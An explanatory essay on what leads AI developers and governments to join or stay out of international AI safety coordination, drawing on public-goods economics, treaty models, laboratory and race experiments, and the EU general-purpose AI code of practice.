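# What makes companies and government agencies join, or stay out of, international AI safety coordination

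## Why an organisation might stay out of an effort that benefits it

International AI safety coordination is the effort by companies, governments and government technical bodies to act together on the risks of advanced AI. The arrangements through which they agree to do this, called coordination mechanisms, include pledges, codes of practice, networks of testing agencies, industry clubs, dialogues between officials and treaties. The most important members are frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level), the governments of the countries where they work, and AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models). Some institutes now have "security" or "standards" in their names.

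Most schemes for managing AI risk are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by a large international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A company or ministry can therefore decline to join, and some do so even though they want the effort to succeed. Economists have a standard explanation for why a rational organisation might leave a task to others even when it would benefit from the result, and it starts from the kind of good the task produces.

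### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep others from using it. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good. The non-AI examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions.

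| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve; computing power for safety tests | Club good: an academic journal; attack warnings that go only to subscribers |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate; a lower risk of AI catastrophe |

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good because it protects people even in countries that contributed nothing to it, and protecting them doesn't reduce anyone else's protection. A warning service for paying members is a club good because many members can share it but outsiders are excluded. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A developer free-rides if it cuts its own safety testing short and still benefits from the public trust that its rivals' testing has earned.

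Suppose ten developers can each spend 3 units on safety work, and each contribution is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten. If all contribute, each receives 10 and spends 3, a net gain of 7. A developer that drops out while the other nine continue receives 9 and spends nothing, so it does better by 2. This advantage is the same however many others contribute, because a developer gets back only 1 of the 3 units it spends. If all ten reason this way, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything. A developer would do better to contribute if only contributors received an extra benefit worth more than 2. It would also contribute, whatever the others did, if it had so much at stake that its own contribution was worth 4 units to it.

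Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of preparing for AI emergencies spread across society, while the costs fall on the firms that must slow development, narrow what they deploy or pay for standby capacity. Mengesha expects holdouts as well as free-riders, because firms resist real constraints unless the rules also bind their competitors. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that safety research consists largely of ideas that rivals can use without funding them, so each firm has reason to fund too little. Both arguments rest on incentives, with support from other industries. They explain why a firm could gain by staying out, but not how often firms stay out for that reason.

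An organisation that stays out may not be free-riding. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of coordination failures in several fields, allows that AI governance may be an assurance problem, in which each party would rather join if enough others do and stays out only because it fears being alone. Such parties need good evidence that others will join, rather than the rewards or penalties that free-riders need.

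### What a group can withhold

AI safety has several parts, which belong in different cells of the table. Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good, AI systems that do not cause harm, from the tools for reaching it. The core good is public, and so are published test methods, since even a company that refused to help develop them can use them.

Other benefits can be withheld from organisations that stay out. A group can share threat intelligence (reports of attacks and misuse) with members only. Leading companies can choose who gets access to their internal systems, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out are more capable than any released publicly. Governments can withhold legal relief. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified crises. Those that file good plans could receive lighter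 enforcement, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Computing power is strictly a private good, because capacity used by one organisation is unavailable to others, but it can serve as an inducement in the same way.

The American nuclear industry shows how a benefit reserved for members can support a public good. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one operator's carelessness could ruin the reputation of all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. The industry's good name is a public good among operators, since they all benefit from it whether or not they belong to the institute. But according to Trout, only members can get a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the inspections inform the premiums.

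An AI safety group that shares threat intelligence only with its members gives others a reason to join. But it also leaves non-members less well defended, and an attack on one of them can harm everyone. The case for withholding a benefit is therefore weaker the more that benefit matters for safety.

### How far the public-good idea fits AI

How many organisations need to join depends on how the public good is produced. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of such goods to AI. For a technical discovery, such as a method for keeping a very capable system under control, one successful effort is enough. Restraint in a race is harder because every capable party must hold back and enforcement is difficult. A common standard largely enforces itself once enough parties use it. Blomquist and colleagues add a weakest-link case, in which unsafe development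 in one country can endanger all the others, so every country needs basic safeguards.

Blomquist and colleagues also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from a public good that it will provide the good alone, like the developer in the example whose contribution of 3 was worth 4 to itself. Great powers may be in this position. A state could set and enforce safety standards because they serve its own interests, keep its technological lead, and still make other countries safer. It can thus contribute a good deal while staying out of a mechanism. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also spur each other to race, which would reduce the benefit.

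One of the paper's three reservations about the public-good idea concerns accountability. A handful of companies and states build frontier models, and calling safety a global responsibility may let them shift part of their own duty onto everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues would rather build up from national rules, as nuclear and aviation safety did, so that it stays clear who is responsible for what.

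Safety work can also advance capabilities. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, helps overseers and may also help engineers build stronger systems. Incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capabilities work, but research on reliability and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) is not, so a state that fears a rival will hesitate to share it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. They argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what the research yields, often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". But they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which is likely to include much of the safety research that also advances capabilities, so the disagreement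 is smaller than it seems. Agreeing on priorities reveals little to a rival, though sharing results may reveal more.

The remaining reservation is about fairness to poorer countries. Safety requirements could slow their access to a technology that others control, much as emissions limits threatened to slow their industrial growth. A government that expects equal duties but an unequal share of the benefits has a reason to stay out even if it does not want to free-ride. The UN climate convention addressed the same concern about emissions limits through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which some members have lighter obligations than others.

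Blomquist and colleagues end with a research agenda that includes the question of what makes organisations willing to take part in international coordination.

### Joining, complying and leaving

Joining a mechanism means formally entering it by signing, becoming a member or sending staff. Complying means doing what it requires. A company can sign and then do nothing, or publish the safety plan that signatories promised without having signed. A count of signatures therefore measures breadth, the number of organisations that join, but reveals little about depth, which is how much a mechanism requires beyond what its members would do anyway.

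Leaving is a separate decision from joining, and it is often hard to detect. Open withdrawal attracts attention, but a member can also stop attending meetings, let a deadline pass, or have the terms rewritten and stay. Easy exit makes joining less risky, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence that a member intends to follow through.

### Companies, governments and technical agencies

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Many developers are start-ups running at large losses, and Trout argues that their managers feel the danger of falling behind more keenly than the danger of a rare catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how well existing law will handle harm from AI. Following a recognised code might help a company show that it took care, but breaking a promise might help someone suing it. Rivals that agree on anything also have to worry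 about competition law. Some staff, however, choose an employer for its record on safety. The State of AI, a news site, describes an employee who joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for that reason and found the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This is one person's account, but a company competing for scarce researchers would have reason to notice it.

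A government may stay out to protect its security or autonomy. It may fear that while it spends on safety, a rival will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list drawbacks that remain even among friendly states: an international agreement limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and can take years to negotiate. A government can fully share a mechanism's aims and still refuse to let outsiders decide how to pursue them.

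A technical agency has no market share or sovereignty to protect, but it can work only on what its mandate allows, needs others to approve its budget, and answers to political leaders who can change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an American example of such a change. A 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, but the requirement disappeared when the administration changed. Agencies can join technical work more easily than political commitments. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document.

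### Five factors in the decision

Five factors cover most of these considerations. Member benefit is whatever an organisation gets only by joining, such as lighter supervision, information or access to a market. Competitive cost is what it loses to rivals by accepting duties they have not accepted, so it shrinks as rivals join.

All firms in an industry benefit from its good reputation, including those that did nothing to earn it, so each has an incentive to free-ride. Signing on publicly may still improve a company's own reputation, which it doesn't share with other firms.

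Government pressure ranges from a minister's invitation to the threat of a law. Trout reports an argument that nuclear operators keep policing each other partly because they still face the threat of stricter regulation.

Design covers who may join, how exact the duties are, who checks that members meet them, and what happens to a member that doesn't. It also includes any minimum participation rule, under which duties begin only once a stated number or set of parties has joined. Such rules play a large role in formal models of joining. Exact duties are easier to check but put some organisations off. Mengesha argues that firms value ambiguity because it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

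The factors overlap in practice. Legal relief for signatories is a member benefit, and when a government offers it, the offer also carries pressure.

### Inferring motives

Nobody can directly observe why an organisation joined. The evidence is the reasons it gives, the pattern of what it signs and refuses to sign, and what it does later.

Stated reasons are the easiest to collect, but they may be statements an organisation can make without consequence, whether or not they are true. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for the change was a collective action problem. In the policy text quoted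 in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that would gladly pause alongside others could write that sentence, but so could one that had never wanted to pause and needed a respectable reason.

What a company says about risk also depends on its audience. The State of AI points out that the risk statements in Anthropic's share prospectus carry legal liability, whereas the company's earlier public warnings had few downsides and helped to set it apart from its competitors. The liability should make the prospectus more reliable than the warnings, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety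 to sound like a normal business.

Patterns of signing are harder to fake. If a company accepts one pledge and refuses another, the difference between the texts is a clue to what it objects to. But the host, the date and the other signatories usually differ too, and a company may be absent only because nobody invited it. Signing may also take little extra work for a company already in several frameworks, since Anthropic, in its account of its own voluntary commitments, reports considerable overlap in what the various frameworks require. Comparisons between members and non-members are also subject to a selection effect, because the companies that sign may be the ones that were already careful.

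Later conduct is uncertain evidence of why a member made a commitment, though it is the most tempting of the three kinds because acting takes more effort than speaking. A member that complies may only be doing what it had already planned, and one that breaks its word may have given it in good faith before conditions changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises when it revised the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, maintains that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy. He was not at Anthropic when it made them. The people who revise a promise are often not the people who gave it, so a company's conduct in 2026 may not show why it committed itself in 2023.

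## When joining pays: models and laboratory experiments

Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so they also use models and experiments. They specify what each party stands to gain or lose, then either work out who would join or pay volunteers to play the situation out. Much of this work began with environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines treaties held together only by their members' own interests, so that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. It finds that when many countries share a resource, such treaties do little better than no treaty at all.

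### Ten developers and one agreement

In a simplified version of the model, ten identical developers each decide whether to join a safety agreement. Each member that complies loses 3.5 units of payoff, and all ten developers, including that member, gain 1 unit each. Outsiders do no safety work. The members decide together whether to comply, and they comply only if it leaves them better off as a group.

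If k members comply, each member nets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. Three members would each lose 0.5, so an agreement of three achieves nothing. With four members, each nets 0.5 and the six outsiders get 4 each. No member will leave, because the other three would then stop complying and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero, and an outsider won't join because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. Larger agreements unravel because members gain by leaving. In an agreement of five, each member nets 1.5 but would get 4 if it left, since the other four would still comply.

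If all ten developers complied, each would net 6.5, for a total gain of 65. The agreement of four produces a total gain of 26. With a hundred developers and everything else unchanged, still only four would join, and they would secure about 4% of the possible gain.

In this model, a higher cost brings in more members, but only because there is less to gain, so a large membership can be a sign that the agreement is worth little. At a cost of 8.5, nine of the ten developers join, but each would net only 1.5 even if all ten complied.

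### Adding a member benefit and a competitive cost

If each developer decides for itself, and members keep complying when another leaves, joining leaves a developer 2.5 worse off than staying out, because it gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own work. A benefit that only members receive makes joining the better choice if it exceeds 2.5, however many others have joined. With a benefit of 3, all ten developers join and each has a net gain of 9.5.

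The benefit of 3 has to depend on complying. If signing is enough to get it, a developer does best by signing and skipping the work.

Rivals that stay out may also take customers from those that join. To include this loss, the model keeps the member benefit at 3 and subtracts 2 multiplied by the share of the other nine developers that stay out. A developer that joins alone therefore loses the full 2.

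| Others that have joined | Competitive cost of joining | Gain from joining rather than staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | −0.83 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 7 | 0.44 | +0.06 |
| 9 | 0 | +0.50 |

Each of the ten developers gains from joining only if at least seven others have joined. It is therefore stable for nobody to join, since no developer wants to go first, and also for everybody to join, since no developer wants to leave. Each developer nets 9.5 if everybody joins and nothing if nobody does. This is an assurance problem, but an observer who sees only that none of the ten has signed can't distinguish it from free-riding.

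### Rules that delay the duties

A minimum participation rule addresses the fear of signing first. Suppose that the duties and the member benefit both begin only when eight developers have signed. The first developer to sign then risks nothing, whereas without the rule it would have lost 1.5. The eighth brings the agreement into force and raises its own payoff from zero to about 7.1. "Nobody signs" is still technically stable, because one signature alone changes nothing, but no developer can lose by signing, whatever the others do.

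If duties begin once eight have joined, each of the eight would rather stay than leave, even if the other seven would carry on without it. If duties began at five, each member would gain about 0.6 by leaving while the other four complied.

The rule helps less against free-riding. If there is no member benefit or competitive cost, and duties begin only when all ten developers have signed, each gets 6.5 if everyone signs and zero if it refuses. All ten therefore sign, provided they believe that nine signatories would give up. But nine could net 5.5 each by going ahead anyway, and a holdout that expects them to do so can expect 9 without doing any work. Barrett's second model, in which members cannot rely on threats they would later rather negotiate away than carry out, produced no more hopeful results.

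The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had a rule of this kind. Its caps became binding only after enough countries had ratified it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged that the rule had done little to change behaviour. Conditional offers also had a poor record. Before Kyoto, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8%. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without caps. A rule that counts ratifications does not remove this competitive disadvantage if the important competitors have no caps even as members.

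### Asking for more, or from more

After the American decision, Canada and Japan had the same worry about competitors. They would ratify only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Negotiators kept both countries in Kyoto by accepting weaker commitments from everyone in exchange for broader membership.

Political scientists had already been arguing about how much treaties can require of states. By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though other states seldom punish violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call these scholars the managerial school. The managerial school holds that states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the economy changes in ways they cannot control. In this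 view, such states need advice, money and a good way to settle disputes. Punishment is expensive and may start a cycle of retaliation that does more harm than the original breach.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think the managerial school has drawn the wrong lesson from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose undemanding ones. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, or how much it demands of states, as well as whether they comply.

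In one model, two countries would each have tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If one cheats on the treaty, the other suspends it for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the suspension lasts two periods. Deeper agreements need heavier punishment because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

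The two sides partly agree. Downs and colleagues grant that new ideas, new technology and changing prices have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, although governments know little about how to bring about such changes. Members of the managerial school want more transparency, and argue that a state has less to gain from a breach it expects others to discover.

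Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of reliable states might agree on stricter terms than a large group could, and might enforce them. This could explain why agreements with many members tend to be shallow, but they say they do not know whether states have to choose between many members and strict terms.

The choice should be less sharp if members can accept different duties, since a mechanism could then admit reluctant members on lighter terms without relaxing anyone else's. The Kyoto Protocol did this, and it shows that broad membership can mean little. According to Barrett, China and India took part only because the treaty required no cuts from them. In the ten-developer example, everyone gets a benefit of 4 if four members do the full amount of safety work, but only 1 if ten signatories each do a tenth of it.

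### Why heavier penalties can drive members away

Even if deep agreements need punishment, raising the penalties may discourage developers from joining, because they consider the penalties when they decide.

Suppose all ten developers have joined, with a member benefit of 3. Each is 0.5 better off than it would be outside, and could gain 2.5 by secretly skipping the work. Inspectors catch a cheat half the time and wrongly penalise an honest member 5% of the time. The penalty must exceed about 5.6 to make cheating unprofitable. If it exceeds 10, honest members leave because they expect to lose more from mistaken penalties than they gain from belonging.

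If inspectors wrongly penalise honest members 10% of the time, no penalty works, because it would have to be above 6.25 to stop cheating and below 5 to keep honest members in. Raising the detection rate to 90% restores a workable range, from about 3.1 to 5. Better inspection deters cheating without driving honest members away, which a larger fine cannot do.

Honest members may also object to heavy penalties because they could one day face them. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders keep trade penalties moderate because they expect that strong pressure from a domestic industry will someday make them want to break the rules themselves.

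Members will put up with severe penalties if leaving would hurt them more. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. It lifted them the following year, shortly before retaliatory European tariffs were due to start. Barrett points out that the United States never considered leaving the organization, because other members could then have imposed higher trade barriers on it.

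### What volunteers do when the danger point is known, and when it isn't

In these models everyone calculates correctly and knows the payoffs. Laboratory experiments use real people, who may miscalculate, and can vary what they know about the payoffs. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at a German university and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged how much they would contribute themselves, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

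When players knew that the threshold was 150, eight out of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of the 20 groups that faced an unknown threshold, and at least 80% likely in the other four.

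Players' pledges did not predict that they would buy fewer chips when the threshold was uncertain. When players knew the threshold, they pledged about 15 chips each and bought about 15. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged about 16 but bought about 8.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 500 students, tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. If the group is about to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold lies, a player who buys one fewer saves €0.95, which is the €1 price less the €0.05 the chip would have earned. But doing so raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. Buying one fewer therefore pays if the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, so theory predicts cooperation below that width and failure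 above it.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The prediction was largely accurate, although players beyond the dividing line bought some chips when the theory predicted they would buy none. The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, in which case only the three middle rows are new evidence.

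Neither experiment tested a minimum participation rule, because players' chip purchases stood regardless of what others did. A third experiment came closer by letting groups choose a game in which players gain by contributing once enough others contribute. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2015), groups of five voted on which of two games to play. In the first, an ordinary public-good game, a contribution cost the contributor 5 and gave every player 2. In the second, called the tipping game, players who contributed nothing also received nothing from the others' contributions, which in effect turned the public good into a club good. In the ten-developer example, the same change would make joining worthwhile once three others had joined, without any further member benefit.

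In one version, the tipping game had no extra cost, and players gained by contributing once two others did. Eleven of 20 groups chose it at the first vote, and the other nine switched at the next. In the other version, each contributor paid an extra 2, so full cooperation yielded 8 per player, compared with 10 in the ordinary game. All 20 groups began with the ordinary game, and ten never left it. They hoped to earn 10 but didn't, because contributions in the ordinary game fell from 62% at the start to 5% by the final round. Groups that switched were soon contributing in full. The groups that had cooperated a little better in the ordinary game were the slowest to switch, because their modest early success kept them in the game that paid less.

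This is fair evidence that people can coordinate when a group withholds benefits from those who don't contribute, and that they may need to see a looser arrangement fail before they choose a stricter one. Public votes helped because a vote for the tipping game showed that the voter intended to contribute. But withholding a benefit is not always wise. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) linked cooperation on a public good to cooperation on trade. Whether the link helped or hurt depended on how much players could gain from trade relative to the public good.

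### Models of an AI race

The environmental models don't include a race, whereas AI developers may believe that the first to succeed will take most of the profit. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). A developer that wins without precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Strategies that earn more spread through a population of 100 developers as others copy them.

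With these speeds, developers in the model face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. They would do better as a group if they took precautions, but competition leads them not to. Above 78%, they take precautions without prompting. Below 33%, the group earns more by taking the risk, so a penalty on all unsafe development makes the group worse off. A regulator may not know the risk in advance, so Han and colleagues looked for an arrangement that would suit all three cases.

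In this arrangement, two developers may promise each other to take precautions, and the promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks its promise is slowed down as a penalty, but there is no penalty for openly declining to promise. Developers still have a reason to promise, because the most successful type of developer in the dilemma range takes precautions only when its rival has promised too. A developer that declines therefore races against a rival that takes no precautions.

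The results were close to what the group would want in each range. At low risk, developers that openly took risks dominated. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the dominant developers promised to take precautions, kept their promises and punished those that cheated. At higher risk, most took precautions without promising. Some false promises persisted when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. An outside institution that punished only broken promises produced similar outcomes.

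The claim that risk-taking is sometimes best for everyone comes from a model in which a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, as a serious AI accident might, skipping precautions would be worthwhile in fewer cases. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, also acknowledges that the models allow only fully safe or fully unsafe development. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), most existing models assume an arms race or a single winner, which may not hold where companies share safety benchmarks or test systems together.

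In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but risked losing everything if they had played unsafely. For a player who made the unsafe choice in every round, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

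The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. People played unsafely about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's previous move did. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically weaker. These patterns fit the idea that many people play safely for as long as their rival does, but they came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause, and the participants had no agreement to join. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models in the same race and found that they played more extremely than people, so simulated players are a poor substitute for human ones here.

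Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could hold back without an agreement. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

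Whether pacing or permanent racing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. If the disaster rate from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these cut-offs, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

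The middle band, the range of risks at which two firms can end up in a race that both would rather avoid, has width (1 − g)β, so it widens as a rival's progress hurts more. Neither firm can escape the race alone, and in one numerical case a leader that slowed down unilaterally earned about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The same problem arises in the ten-developer example, and it gives some theoretical support to companies that offer to slow down only if their rivals do.

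### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's capabilities only when a model is released. A firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Such delays do occur, since leading AI companies keep stronger systems in-house. Most of the other models assume that a breach is visible. In Barrett's model, members know when one of them has left, and participants in the race experiment could see their rival's last move. An AI company's signature is public, but much of what it promises to do happens inside the company. As the penalty example showed, when inspection is poor, there may be no penalty that deters cheating without driving out honest members.

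The assumption that all players are identical also fits frontier AI poorly. In the example, a rule that starts obligations at eight signatures works because any eight developers are enough. But if one rival is so strong that its absence alone accounts for 1 of the 2 units of competitive cost, joining leaves a developer 0.5 units worse off while that rival stays out, even if the other eight have all joined. A participation rule for frontier AI would probably have to name the essential parties or require that members together hold a minimum share of total capability. Each essential party would then have a veto and could ask for something in return for joining.

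The assumption that players know the threshold may fit AI least well. In the chip experiments, cooperation broke down when the uncertainty about the threshold grew from 10 chips to 20, even though players knew the range and the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they did not know the odds either. Groups did better if players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. AI developers have no agreed unit for safety work, let alone a range within which the danger point must lie. A minimum participation rule gives them one threshold everyone can see, the number of signatures, but it determines only when the duties begin. Members would still have to decide how much safety work is enough.

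## The EU code of practice: joining in exchange for an easier way to obey the law

In the ten-developer example, a developer that stayed out of the agreement avoided the whole cost of the safety work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs because EU law already requires the work. The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU. A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, while one that refuses has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way.

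Joining should therefore put a company at little competitive disadvantage, since the law still requires rivals that stay out to do the work. The benefit is also modest, because signatories deal with their regulator on easier terms but the law requires no less of them.

The EU had already tried a pledge without this benefit. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited companies to join the AI Pact and adopt some of the Act's main duties before they became binding. About 100 companies signed, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but X, Meta and Apple declined (Bustamante, 2024, *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*). Those four signatories later signed the code, while Meta and Apple have not. The easier legal route may therefore have changed few minds among the largest companies. The comparison is rough because the Pact dealt with matters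 such as facial recognition databases and the labelling of AI content, while the code goes much further into the safety of advanced models.

### Three chapters

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between July 2024 and July 2025. They went through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, according to a European Commission Q&A page. The code has three chapters, which a company can sign together or separately.

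The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and that the copyright chapter helps a provider draw up the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Such risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

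Commitment 8 of the safety chapter shows how detailed the code is. A provider must decide who inside the company oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. It must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8, appeared more than a year after the code. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that is where providers most need clarification, so a company that signed in 2025 evidently did not know everything it would have to do.

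The Commission maintains that the code adds nothing to the duties in the Act. If that is right, the depth, as Downs and colleagues used the word for treaties, comes from the Act, and the code contributes to safety by turning broad legal duties into steps that someone can check.

### What a signature changes

In July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how it will treat signatories and non-signatories. Its *General FAQ* for companies thinking of signing repeats most of these terms.

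| | Company that signs and follows the code | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the code | Must use other adequate means, report its measures to the Commission's AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act |
| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether the company is following the code | The AI Office may ask more often for information and for access to test models |
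| Fines | The Commission may count commitments that the company has carried out as a mitigating factor | No mitigation from the code |
| Year to August 2026 | The AI Office treated incomplete implementation as good faith | The AI Office offered help, but not this assurance |

The guidelines suggest that a non-signatory could explain how it complies with the law through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. A company that does this has to study the code closely despite refusing to sign it, and may end up doing as much work as if it had signed.

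A company can have its fine reduced only for commitments it has implemented, not just for signing the code. The size of the reduction is unknown. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, and the guidelines add only that it "may" treat them as mitigating.

Following the code also gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, but the code carries no such presumption. The Commission calls the code a temporary tool for use until standards exist. Companies that did not sign the code will be able to use the standards too, so much of the advantage of having signed may then disappear.

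The good-faith assurance protected signatories less than it seems to, because the Commission could not fine any model provider before 2 August 2026. A more useful promise for that year was to cooperate closely with signatories so they could keep launching models in the EU without delay.

Signatories can also discuss how to apply the code with the AI Office, in a taskforce that they set up and the office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that joined it, and that the taskforce first met at the end of January 2026. Early knowledge of how a regulator interprets its own rules and the chance to influence that interpretation are both club goods.

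A signatory gives up very little freedom in exchange for these benefits. It can withdraw at any time. Article 101 of the Act, which covers fines for model providers, lists breaches of the Act and failures to cooperate with the Commission as grounds for fines, but not breaches of the code. A company that signs and falls short loses the easier way to comply and some goodwill, which leaves it in roughly the same position as a company that never signed.

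### What legal certainty might be worth

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

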